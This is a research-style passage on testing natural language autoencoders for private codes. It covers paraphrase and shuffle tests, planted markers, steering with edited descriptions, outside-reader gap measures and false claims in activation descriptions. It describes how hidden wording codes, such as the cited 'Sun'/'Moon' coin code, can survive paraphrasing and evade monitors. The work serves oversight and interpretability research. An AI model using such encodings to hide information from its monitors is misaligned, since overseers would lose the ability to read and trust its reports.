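The pair with a wording code has the highest FVE of the three, so a trainer who looked only at that column would choose it. But more than half of its gain disappears when the descriptions are paraphrased. With 500 equal directions, the final gap corresponds to about 220 bits, far more than a shuffled order could explain. Unless the paraphraser is dropping content, much of the information the reconstructor uses must be in the wording.

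In the ambiguous pair, about a quarter of the gain disappears. A modest code would explain this, but so would an unusual style in the describer, which the paraphraser replaces with prose the reconstructor wasn't trained on. The later descriptions may also be denser, so the paraphraser loses more detail than it did at first. We can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right.

### When the test raises a false alarm

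A reconstructor trained on one describer's texts may reconstruct activations less accurately from paraphrases, even when they contain all the same information, because the wording is unfamiliar. To check for this, researchers can train two new reconstructors from the same starting weights on the same activations, giving one the original descriptions and the other the paraphrases. These two have to be compared with each other rather than with the original reconstructor, because a new reconstructor with less training might do worse than the original on any text.

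Suppose the fresh reconstructors for the ambiguous pair reach 0.69 on the originals and 0.67 on the paraphrases. Then the paraphrases contain nearly all the information, and most of the 0.10 gap came from unfamiliar style. If the reconstructors reached only 0.60 on the paraphrases, the paraphrases would have lost something that training cannot recover, which could be a code or ordinary content.

To tell whether a paraphrase removed a code or lost content, someone has to compare it with the original. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) makes this comparison for summaries of financial and employment details. For every combination of hidden channel and paraphrasing prompt, a model compared 100 originals with their paraphrases and marked the content as preserved or degraded. Some paraphrases became vague about high expenses or negative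 cash flow, which made the model that read them more likely to accept the applicant. A paraphraser for activation descriptions could similarly soften "the model suspects a test" into "the model considers the context", which would lower FVE even if the original description contained no code.

The judge needs testing too. Denamganaï's judge recognized identical pairs as having the same meaning 97.5% of the time and heavily corrupted pairs as different every time, but these easy cases are little evidence that it would notice one missing detail. FVE can't replace the judge here. When Denamganaï changed a single claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", the angle to the true activation grew by only 0.06 degrees on average, about a thirtieth of the effect of a light paraphrase. A rewriter could therefore introduce factual errors that the trainer wouldn't see in the score.

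### What the test misses

A faithful paraphrase preserves any code carried by false claims, so FVE won't drop even if the describer writes about welders whenever the passage is about eggs. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* gives evidence that this worry is practical, because the pair that began from false descriptions reconstructed almost as well as the normal one. A rewriting test on that pair could easily have found no problem.

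The test can also miss conventions carried by quotations, since a paraphraser may copy them unchanged. In Denamganaï's worked example, the light paraphrase preserved both quotations. A stricter test would keep the final quoted word, which readers can check, and replace every other quotation with a plain statement of what it conveys.

Paraphrasing also preserves the describer's selection of facts. A describer could mention the weather in a travel article only when the model predicts that a list will follow. Every paraphrase would still mention the weather, so rewording would not remove the remark's second meaning.

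Averages can hide a rare code. Suppose 2% of descriptions depend on a wording code, and rewriting lowers their FVE from 0.70 to 0.20. The average falls by only 0.01, which looks healthy. But an auditor might care most about those descriptions, for instance if they all concern deception. The trainer should look at the worst-affected descriptions as well as the average, and rewrite each of them several times with different models. If only one rewrite fails, its wording was probably an unlucky choice. If they all fail while the meaning stays the same, the trainer should examine the original wording more closely.

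Garbled text defeats the test in a different way. A paraphraser given "whisk whisk til ;; ovo" has no meaning to preserve, so it may copy the string, which leaves the code intact, or replace it with a guess. People will catch garbled codes much more reliably by reading the descriptions than by comparing scores.

### Planting a code to check the test

A small gap is reassuring only if the test would detect a code when one is present. The most direct way to check is to add a known code to the descriptions and see whether rewriting removes it.

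The trainer picks a direction in activation space that the descriptions don't already convey and ties a harmless choice of wording to the sign of the activation's component along it. For example, a script could put the remark on tone first when the component is positive and second when it is negative. A copy of the reconstructor then trains on the marked texts until it uses the marker. If the component has a normal distribution, knowing its sign removes $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of its variance. A direction with 1% of the total variance would raise FVE by about 0.006, and ten such directions, each with its own marker, would raise it by about 0.06. The trainer can plant codes of several sizes and find the smallest one that the test detects.

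Rewriting should bring FVE back down to where it was without the marker. If it doesn't, the paraphraser is leaving that kind of marker in place, and a clean result on the real descriptions is little evidence that they contain no similar codes. It makes sense to plant separate codes in the order of remarks, synonyms, punctuation and invented names. Codes in invented names will probably survive any faithful paraphrase, but planting them at least shows the trainer how much the test misses.

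The marker has to carry information, and it is safest to add it after joint training, because training can remove it. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, the sentence about Carthage vanished within 100 iterations. A trainer who planted a marker like that in the warm start and tested at the end would find no gap, because the marker would already be gone.

Researchers who study hidden reasoning already use known positives. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a model trained to encode its reasoning. A measure of how well the reasoning withstands paraphrasing was negative for this model in both rewriting modes tried, whether Gemini or GPT did the paraphrasing, so the result didn't depend on a single paraphraser.

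The instructions to the paraphraser can matter as much as the choice of model. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* compares two prompts. One tells the paraphraser to use a standard style while keeping the structure and all the details. The other tells it to keep the content but disrupt every possible hidden channel, including formatting, word choice, sentence structure and Unicode characters. A code in the order of remarks could survive the first prompt. The second is a better starting point for an NLA, but its more aggressive rewriting makes it more important to check for lost content.

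Targeted edits can detect codes whose effect is too small to distinguish from the error that any paraphrase adds. If a trainer suspects that the choice between "hound" and "dog" carries information, they can replace one with the other throughout and change nothing else. The error should barely rise unless the suspicion is right. In Denamganaï's experiment, swapping one word added about 0.05 degrees of error, compared with 1.78 for a light paraphrase, so a small code is much easier to detect with a targeted edit.

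### A schedule for a training run

FVE rises fastest early on, so checks should be more frequent at the start. They should continue after the curve flattens, in case a code forms slowly. This schedule would be reasonable for a run of 500 steps.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| After the warm start | Paraphrase and shuffle 1,000 descriptions to get the baseline gap; count writing defects |
| Steps 25, 50 and 100 | Repeat with the same activations and paraphraser; read about 30 descriptions |
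| Every 100 steps after that | Repeat, rewrite the worst cases with a second paraphraser, and test whether the descriptions are still useful |
| Before anyone relies on the pair | Train the two fresh reconstructors and run the planted codes |

The regular checks take little compute compared with the training. A run as large as Bazzani and Mossing's would sample about a million descriptions. Paraphrasing 1,000 of them at each of eight checkpoints takes 8,000 model calls, and shuffling doesn't require a model.

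The tests of usefulness belong in the schedule because descriptions can become less useful to an auditor even if no private code develops, as they did for math methods and book dates in Bazzani and Mossing's runs. The rewriting gap could stay flat throughout such a decline.

### What to do when a check fails

The trainer should first repeat the test with a second paraphraser and have someone compare the worst-affected descriptions with their rewrites. If the gap remains and the meaning is intact, the two fresh reconstructors will show whether unfamiliar style explains it. Training can pause in the meantime, because further training would entrench a real code.

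If the evidence still points to a code, the safest response is to go back to the last checkpoint with a normal gap and change the training before continuing. Going back can undo useful improvements, since in Bazzani and Mossing's runs the descriptions kept getting better for most of training at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, and at mentioning concepts that researchers had injected.

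The right change depends on the failure. If the wording is loaded, a higher KL penalty or paraphrasing some descriptions before the reconstructor reads them addresses the problem directly. If the writing gets worse but there is no wording code, removing the logarithm from the reward is the easiest change to try. Flow-NLA is a larger change, but in the runs by Lek and colleagues it limited the growth in writing defects to between 0.23 and 0.32 per description. For false claims, a short final phase with an accuracy judge is the better remedy.

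A paraphraser used in training can no longer serve as the test, because the describer may have adapted to it. Later checks need a paraphraser from a different model family and a new set of planted codes.

An auditor who receives a finished pair can't go back to an earlier checkpoint, but can still paraphrase each important description several times and run the released reconstructor on the paraphrases. If reconstruction gets much worse with every paraphrase, the auditor should not rely on the plain reading of that description without other evidence.

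## Testing whether the plain meaning carries the information

Faithfully rewording a description does not break a code such as using "welders" to mean eggs. A researcher can instead change the description's meaning and check whether the rebuilt activation changes to match. The researcher can also give the description to a reader outside the pair and measure what that reader learns from it.

### Steering with an edited description

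Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and used the edits to change the model's output. They ran the original description $z$ and the edited description $z'$ through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two vectors, and added it to the model's own activation $h$ at that token:

$$\Delta = AR(z') - AR(z), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

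The factor $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length.

In one case, the model had to finish a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of the activation at the line break already mentioned that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. With a large enough $\alpha$, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

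Both new endings were words in the edited description, so the added vector may just have made those words more likely. A second case avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt showed that even numbers earn a reward. Adding that line changed Opus 4.6's answers from always odd to almost always even, and the model never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions from the token at the end of the line and edited them to say that even numbers are penalized instead of rewarded. They averaged the resulting vector over five descriptions and added it at that token only. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. Every answer was still a number.

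Both results are evidence against a code in the edited words. If the pair had used "rabbit" to signal a short line, for example, replacing it with "mouse" should have changed the length of the line and not its rhyme. But the subtraction largely cancels whatever the two descriptions share, so the test would miss a code in the order of the snippets.

The formula also hides how much the edited words matter to the reconstruction, because it divides $\Delta$ by its length. Suppose all activations have length 1, the two reconstructions differ by 0.05, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The vector added to the model is then ten times as long as the change the edit produced. A word that barely affects the reconstruction could still steer the model well, so anyone who runs this test should also report the length of $\Delta$.

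The number case has a simpler explanation that the random vector doesn't rule out. Opus gives odd numbers by default, so a vector that only weakened its representation of the reward would have the same effect as one that represented a penalty. Asking for any whole number, odd or even, would distinguish these explanations, because a vector that represented a penalty should then push odd answers above their usual rate.

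Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld object more broadly that adding the vector may be much like telling the model in its prompt that even numbers are penalized. The altered state clearly influences the answer, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. This matters less to a trainer worried about private codes than to an auditor, because "penalized" had its ordinary effect in any of these cases.

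### Checking the rebuilt activation directly

A trainer can also test edits without steering, by making the same change in the source passage and in the description. Suppose the passage describes a dog asleep in a garden, and the description mentions a garden. Replacing "garden" with "kitchen" in both changes the activation from $h$ to $h'$ and the description from $z$ to $z'$. If the reconstructor uses the word's ordinary meaning, $AR(z')-AR(z)$ should have roughly the same direction and length as $h'-h$. If "garden" had become a code for the past tense, the reconstruction would move in a direction that has little to do with gardens.

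Dingeto made more edits, but only to the descriptions. A language model replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives in descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B pair. On Dingeto's scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), the original descriptions scored 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases. The reconstructor therefore got little information from most of these details, whether through their plain meaning or through a code.

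Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound, because the method missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Several claims may also carry the same information, so changing one does little. Overly broad edits can instead inflate the share of claims that seem to matter. That share was about seven times as high with another editing model, which got nearly a third of its edits wrong, mostly by rewriting nearby text along with the claim.

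Masking whole classes of words had much larger effects. When Dingeto masked the content words (mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives), the score fell from 0.84 to 0.04. Masking the function words, such as "the" and "of", lowered it only to 0.72. The reconstructor in this pair evidently depends on the general subject matter and not on small grammatical choices. But masking the content words would also destroy a code in which "welders" stands for eggs, so the test rules out codes in function words far better than codes in content words.

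### Editing the activation and reading the description

Researchers can also test the describer by changing an activation in a known way and reading the resulting description. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with word analogies, using the describer-reconstructor pairs that Anthropic released for four open models. For the best-known analogy, "man" is to "king" as "woman" is to "queen", they added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the activation for "man", and checked whether the describer mentioned "queen".

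Across about 30,000 such combinations, the describers named the target word in 80% to 87% of descriptions when the activations came from the words themselves. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word. To check whether the target appeared only because "woman" already suggests "queen", Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked separately at analogies where the describer never named the target when given the third word's activation alone. Given the combined vector, the describers still named it in 77% to 82% of descriptions.

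A describer that had swapped the meanings of its nouns would fail this test, because the score depends on the ordinary English word. The results are weaker at positions away from the word itself. At one of the later positions in the chat format, no describer mentioned any of the four words. The test covers only single words, and a describer could name them all correctly while encoding other information in its phrasing.

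Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on the model's awareness of being tested, which matters to auditors. They built a vector from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't say so, then added it to Opus 4.6's activations on six evaluations. Descriptions mentioned being tested more often when they steered towards this awareness and less often when they steered away from it, even on evaluations where the model's output never mentioned a test. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way. The descriptions follow the change in the activation, but "the model believes this is a test" may be too specific a name for what changed.

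### Why the pair's own reconstructor is the wrong reader

In Chalnev's matching test, from *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, each reconstruction was compared with 1,000 activations. The correct activation was the closest match 95.7% of the time and among the closest five 99.1% of the time. But the reconstructor had been trained with the describer, and a pair that used a scrambled vocabulary would score just as well. The test therefore shows only that the reconstructor can decode the text of the describer it was trained with.

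Chalnev also gave the descriptions to an outside reader, GPT-5, which answered yes-or-no questions about the source text. The table compares its accuracy with that of linear probes that read the activations directly, using the last token of each text.

| Question | Probe on the activation | GPT-5 reading the description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| What is the person's gender? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
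| Is the text about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is it singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |

GPT-5 learned a good deal about sports and tense from the descriptions but only a little about gender, a difference that could not be seen in the near-perfect matching score. Along with each description, GPT-5 also received weights showing which words the reconstructor had relied on most. These could have helped it, so its results may overstate what an outsider would learn from the descriptions alone.

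Denamganaï found that even the pair's own reconstructor has a limited ability to distinguish right descriptions from wrong ones. For each of 40 conversations, the test compared the right description with eight descriptions of other conversations, and the right one gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the right description in a single false claim, the right one gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance.

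Denamganaï concludes that descriptions can identify an activation without helping a monitor tell true claims about it from false ones. However, the experiment treated the describer's own text as the true version. The describer makes many false claims, so some edits may have replaced one falsehood with another. In those cases, there was no reason to expect the original to do better than the edited version.

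### What a blind judge can learn

Lek and colleagues ran the most thorough test with an outside reader, using the judge from their comparison of Flow-NLA with the standard reward. For each description, it received a question with a list of possible answers, but neither the source text nor the activation. The questions were of three types:

- **Properties of the text.** Twelve tasks with 1,344 examples covered meaning (such as topic and sentiment), names, and grammar (such as tense and number).
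- **The continuation.** For 500 documents, the judge had to pick the next 32 tokens from ten candidates.
- **The model's response.** For 248 conversations, the judge predicted whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

The table gives the results for the four pairs that Anthropic released. The last column is a macro-F1 score, which weights the three kinds of response equally even though some are rarer.

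| Target model | Properties of the text | Continuation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 65.1 |

Random guessing would pick the right continuation only 10% of the time, so the plain meaning of these descriptions clearly carries a lot of information, even though the source doesn't support over three-quarters of their checkable claims. But the task may be fairly easy. If the nine wrong candidates come from unrelated documents, a reader who knows only the topic can reject most of them.

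Lek and colleagues therefore added a harder comparison that a vague description can't pass. They paired sources with similar wording and wrote a question that the two sources answer differently. In their example, Alice lends Bob a book in one source, Bob lends Alice a book in the other, and the question is who lent it. The judge answers once with the right description and once with the description of the other source. The score is

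$$\ln\frac{p(y\mid z_{\text{right}})}{p(y\mid z_{\text{other}})}$$

where $p(y\mid z)$ is the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer $y$ after reading $z$. A description that mentions only the lending of a book would score 0. In new runs on three models, the average rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 nats after the warm start to between 1.2 and 2.4 within the first few hundred updates.

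Lek and colleagues split this score into the benefit of the right description and the harm done by the other source's description, and most of the rise came from the harm. This imbalance is mostly a product of the logarithm, because the same ability to read descriptions produces a larger harm than benefit on a log scale. Without a description, the judge gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Suppose a good description raises the correct answer to 0.9. The benefit is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats. With the other source's description, the judge is just as confident in that source's answer, so the correct one falls to 0.1 and the harm is ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61 nats.

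The benefit is easier to interpret because it can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It rose from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49 nats, which means the typical probability given to the correct answer rose from about 0.60–0.67 to 0.68–0.82. Joint training therefore made the plain meaning more informative, which would be surprising if most of the new information had gone into a code. However, both parts levelled off after about 200 updates, while FVE usually keeps rising for much longer. The later gains in FVE could come from plain details that no question covered or from information that the judge couldn't read.

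### Questions the source text can't answer

A describer that copied the passage would do well on most of these tasks. Bazzani and Mossing looked for questions that are hard to answer from the text itself. They asked Qwen3-8B to name a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. The model received either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from that text. They phrased each question in 32 ways, and with almost every phrasing the model was more accurate when it read the descriptions than when it read the text.

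Copying can't explain that result, because the reader that had the whole text did worse. But the describer and reconstructor both started training from the same model that served as the reader, so the reader may share associations with them that people don't have. A judge from another model family would better test the plain meaning.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions explain the model's behavior. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then decided, from the description alone, whether the mark had misled the model. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 iterations. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation may contain little information about what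 the model would have done without the mark, in which case no description could reveal it.

### Measuring the advantage of a reader who can decode

High scores from an outside reader show that the plain meaning carries information, but not that it carries everything the reconstructor uses. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* defines a measure for the difference. It involves a receiver, who may know the code, and a sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't. Both do the same task with and without the text. The improvement that the text $Z$ brings to a reader is

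$$I = U(\text{with } Z) - U(\text{without } Z)$$

where $U$ is the reader's score, such as accuracy. The normalized gap is then

$$\tilde\Delta = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sentinel}}}{I_{\text{receiver}}}$$

A gap of 0 means that both readers benefit equally, and a gap of 1 means that only the receiver benefits.

One experiment used a code much like "welders" for eggs. A model tracked a coin through a series of flips after being trained to reason with "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The gap was 0.70 when the sentinel was a model trained on the same task without code words. A larger codebook, which added "East" for heads and "West" for tails, raised the gap to 0.92. When the receiver and sentinel were the same model, the gap was about zero.

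A faithful paraphrase keeps "Sun" and "Moon" because they are part of the apparent meaning. In a test with the larger codebook, a paraphraser trained only to preserve the answer left the code largely intact. Another paraphraser, also rewarded for closing the gap, nearly closed it by making the text understandable to the sentinel. The same paper advises against relying on rewriting tests alone, citing earlier schemes that survive paraphrasing.

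The result depends heavily on the task. In another experiment, a simple cipher scrambled the letters in a model's reasoning but left the numbers alone. The gap stayed near zero for predicting the answers to math problems, but it rose sharply for detecting remarks that the model was being evaluated as more words were scrambled. A describer could similarly convey a passage's topic in plain language and the model's suspicions in a private code, so the tasks have to include the subjects that auditors care about.

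The choice of sentinel also affects the gap. A weak sentinel can benefit more from a text than a strong receiver does because it had more to learn, which makes the gap negative. A sentinel that reasons for long enough may work out the code. When the sentinels were made to reason for longer about the coin texts, they recovered the meanings of "Sun" and "Moon" more often and the gap shrank. A sentinel meant to measure what an ordinary reader would understand should see one description at a time and have little room to reason about it.

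### Applying the measure to a describer

The measure needs some adaptation for an NLA because the reconstructor outputs a vector rather than answers to questions. To get answers, the trainer picks a property with known labels, such as whether a passage is in the past tense, and trains a linear probe to predict it from reconstructions. The reconstructor and this probe together are the receiver, and an outside language model that reads the description is the sentinel.

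The table shows three invented results for passages of which half are in the past tense, so that guessing gives 50%.

| Case | Probe on the activation | Probe on the reconstruction | Outside reader | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 97% | 92% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Information lost | 97% | 62% | 60% | 0.17 |
| Private code | 97% | 92% | 60% | 0.76 |

The outside reader does equally badly in the last two cases, either because the information is lost and the description barely conveys the tense to anyone, or because the reconstructor recovers the tense from a code the outside reader can't interpret. Chalnev's results on gender leave both explanations open, since the probe scored 81.0% on the activations and GPT-5 scored 61.3% from the descriptions. Running a probe on the reconstructions would show which is right.

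A positive gap can arise without a private code. The reconstructor was trained on many descriptions and may have learned that recipes in the training data are rarely in the past tense, which an outside reader can't know. Measuring the gap after the warm start and again later would show how much of it joint training added. A stricter comparison would use a second reconstructor, trained only on descriptions from an outside model, with its own probe. It would also learn what usually goes with recipes, but without being exposed to the jointly trained pair's habits.

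The trainer can ask an outside reader only about properties that have a name, so no question would reveal a code for the activation's component along a direction that matches no familiar concept. The describer and reconstructor might use such a code, and finding it requires a reader that outputs a whole vector.

### Swapping reconstructors between pairs

A reconstructor from a separately trained pair would be such a reader. The trainer would train two pairs in the same way on the same target model and layer, then give each reconstructor the other pair's descriptions. Each reconstructor should be able to use information in plain English, but not information carried by a convention that only the other pair developed. Denamganaï compares the describer's situation to zero-shot coordination, a problem in multi-agent learning where agents that trained together have to work with partners they have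 never met. Both a human reader and the other pair's reconstructor are partners of this kind.

No published study appears to have made this swap between separately trained NLAs. Dingeto's independent reconstructor comes closest, since it was not trained on the pair's descriptions and couldn't use most of the false words that carried a code. But it was not part of another pair, and the test used small synthetic worlds. Blasi Núñez and colleagues reused the released pairs on fine-tuned versions of the pairs' target models, but they kept each describer with its own reconstructor, so any convention between the two would have carried over.

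The experiment would need little new training. Bazzani and Mossing trained each of their four recipes with three random seeds, and every reconstructor with a given recipe predicts the same kind of activation. Lek and colleagues retrained a pair for Qwen2.5-7B at the layer that Anthropic's released pair uses, with example descriptions from a Qwen model instead of Claude. Swapping reconstructors between the retrained pair and Anthropic's would be more informative than swapping between seeds, because pairs that learn from the same examples can share habits of wording from the start, and a swapped reconstructor could still use those habits.

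Some loss is likely even without a code, since each reconstructor was trained on its own describer's style. Suppose swapping lowers FVE from 0.36 to 0.32 after the warm start, and FVE without swapping reaches 0.70 by the end of training. If swapping then lowers it to 0.65, the two pairs still use nearly the same language. If it lowers it to 0.45, their languages have diverged, and the trainer should look for the cause by paraphrasing the descriptions before the other reconstructor reads them. If paraphrasing recovers much of the loss, the difference was mainly stylistic. If it doesn't, the pairs may have come to use the same words for different things, which an outside reader could check against the source passages.

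## Judging descriptions that reconstruct well but say false things

Anyone who checks descriptions against their source passages will find many false claims. The claims are fluent, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation despite them. Paraphrasing the descriptions or measuring FVE doesn't expose them. They are the hardest cases to classify, because the same false sentence could be padding, a rough guess that conveys the right theme, or part of a private code.

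### How many claims are false

Lek and colleagues measured the rate in the four pairs that Anthropic released. A judge model read each passage and its description, split the description into assertions, and marked each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It had to quote evidence from the passage for the first two verdicts. It counted anything that reasonably followed from the passage as supported, and it skipped predictions about upcoming text and claims about the model's hidden computation.

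| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text in those claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The two larger models have lower rates, but four pairs are too few to establish a trend. The passages may also make the rates higher than they would be on ordinary documents. Lek and colleagues took them from classification datasets, and the one they print, about the singer Jonn Hart, is only 12 words long. A describer that writes up to 150 tokens about one short sentence has few true things to say.

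Fraser-Taliente and colleagues grouped claims by how specific they were, using the Claude Opus 4.6 pair on ordinary text and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. About 64% of claims about themes were judged true, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about finer details. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the describer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the real annals of the Joseon dynasty, which the passage does not mention.

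### Whether training adds false claims

The index that Lek and colleagues found rising with FVE in their own training runs combines false claims and bad writing:

$$I(t)=\frac12\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)}+\frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

Here $R(t)$ is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted at step $t$, $D(t)$ is the number of writing defects per description, and step 0 is the end of the warm start. Its correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in the Claude pairs stayed roughly flat.

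These results conflict less than they seem to, because the index mostly tracks bad writing. Across the three runs, defects rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per description, while the share of false claims rose by at most 11 percentage points. The Qwen pair ended with 1.63 defects per description and 83.7% false claims, so its defects must have grown by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.6, and its share of false claims by a factor of no more than 1.15. By this estimate, defects account for over four-fifths of the rise in its index. Both groups agree that writing gets worse during training, so they disagree only about a fairly small rise in false claims from an already high level.

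Several differences between the experiments could explain that rise. The runs on open models reached an FVE of about 0.75, compared with 0.61 for the Opus pair, so they may have gone further into a stage where descriptions gain more details. Their describers had 150 tokens instead of nearly 500, and a tight limit may favor packing in specific claims, which are the ones most often wrong. A Qwen model wrote their example descriptions, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote those for the Claude pairs. The Claude activations may also contain more detail for a describer to report.

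The size and age of the target model can't be the whole explanation, because Flow-NLA kept the rate near or below its starting level on the same three models. The standard reward therefore seems to contribute, although Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between their runs limit this conclusion. Descriptions from Zhang and Turner's normal pair also became less plausible during training, but that pair used one of the same small models. Running one judge on descriptions from the Claude pairs and the open pairs at several checkpoints would at least show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in measurement.

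### Deleting one claim at a time

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested which claims the reconstructor uses by deleting individual claims from the Opus descriptions and measuring how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the passage raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns held only on average, and the results for single transcripts were too noisy to use the reconstruction error for fact-checking.

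Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that training did not remove the false claims, though they note that it might be expected to if true claims help reconstruction more. The false claims may persist because the activation often lacks the true detail, so the describer can only guess or leave it out. When a related but wrong name gives a better reconstruction than no name, the wrong name earns more reward.

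The comparison between true and false claims also has a confounder. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that in open-model pairs, the last paragraph of a description, which usually quotes the final token correctly, matters far more to reconstruction than the rest. If those quotations were among the true claims in the Opus test, they could explain much of the true claims' advantage. A fairer test would compare true and false claims of similar length and specificity from the same part of the description.

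### Identifying an activation while getting a claim wrong

Denamganaï changed claims instead of deleting them. An outside model rewrote each description to alter one, two or four claims, leaving 96% to 98% of the words and every quotation intact. A judge then kept only the rewrites whose meaning had changed. The reconstructor had never ranked a description from another conversation above the correct one, but it ranked the original above these false versions only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

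The reconstructor picked the right activation from 40 candidates 94.9% of the time when given an altered description containing a false claim, compared with 95.0% when given the original.

The angles between the vectors show why the reconstructor has so much trouble. The original reconstruction lies about 22 degrees from the true activation. Replacing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, but almost at a right angle to the existing error. If an error of $\theta$ is followed by a sideways move of $\varphi$, the new error $\theta'$ satisfies

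$$\cos\theta'=\cos\theta\,\cos\varphi$$

With angles of 22 and 1.6 degrees, the new error is about 22.06 degrees. The increase of 0.06 degrees matches the average that Denamganaï measured for rival descriptions with one false claim. Using another activation's description instead increased the error by 23.86 degrees. For vectors of length 1, the false claim adds only about 0.0007 to the squared error, while the other activation's description adds about 0.46, over 600 times as much.

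The reconstructor therefore does respond to the changed word, but its reconstruction ends up hardly any further from the original activation. As a result, training barely rewards the describer for getting that word right. Rewards for different descriptions of the same activation vary for many other reasons, and that variation would usually hide a difference of 0.0007.

There may still be a weak preference for the original claims. Random one-word swaps, not deliberately false, gave results between 48% and 51%, while rivals with one false claim gave 60.2%. Denamganaï had predicted the opposite, that fluent falsehoods would be harder to reject than random swaps. But the 95% interval for the 60.2% is 47.1% to 72.8%, and the experiment used one released pair and at most 40 conversations.

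Denamganaï suggests that the reconstructor's output may contain more information about whether a description is true than its angle to the activation captures. A small probe on that output distinguished original descriptions from cosmetically altered ones with a score of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the angle. But Denamganaï defines cosmetic alterations as ones that preserve meaning, so the probe may have learned only to recognize the describer's style. It needs testing on the false rivals before anyone relies on it to detect falsehood.

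### Why reconstruction can't certify an explanation

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction shows that a description is sufficient, not that it is true. To support this, they divide descriptions into clauses that identify an activation and clauses that characterize what it does. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The clause about the words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, deleting the clause about bad news doesn't change the reconstruction, and replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class may change the reconstruction very little.

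They contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, which had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers believed that an internal feature stood for Texas, so they suppressed it and substituted a feature for California. The model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The explanation predicted the effect of changing the model, and a different answer would have counted against it.

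The deletion test doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the input text, none of which explained what the model was doing. Šekrst and Geld also argue that one would expect the same results if the reconstructor rewarded closeness in meaning, because true claims are usually the closest, followed by related false claims and then unrelated ones.

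This argument shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation, but it doesn't establish how often true and false explanations reconstruct equally well. If the activation represents softening bad news, and the reconstructor uses words in their ordinary sense, a claim about social class should usually move the reconstruction in the wrong direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that explanatory words can move the reconstruction, as "penalized" did in the steering experiment on odd and even numbers. Researchers have to measure how strongly this favors true explanations, and Denamganaï's 56% to 64% is only a rough guide because it concerns claims about the conversation.

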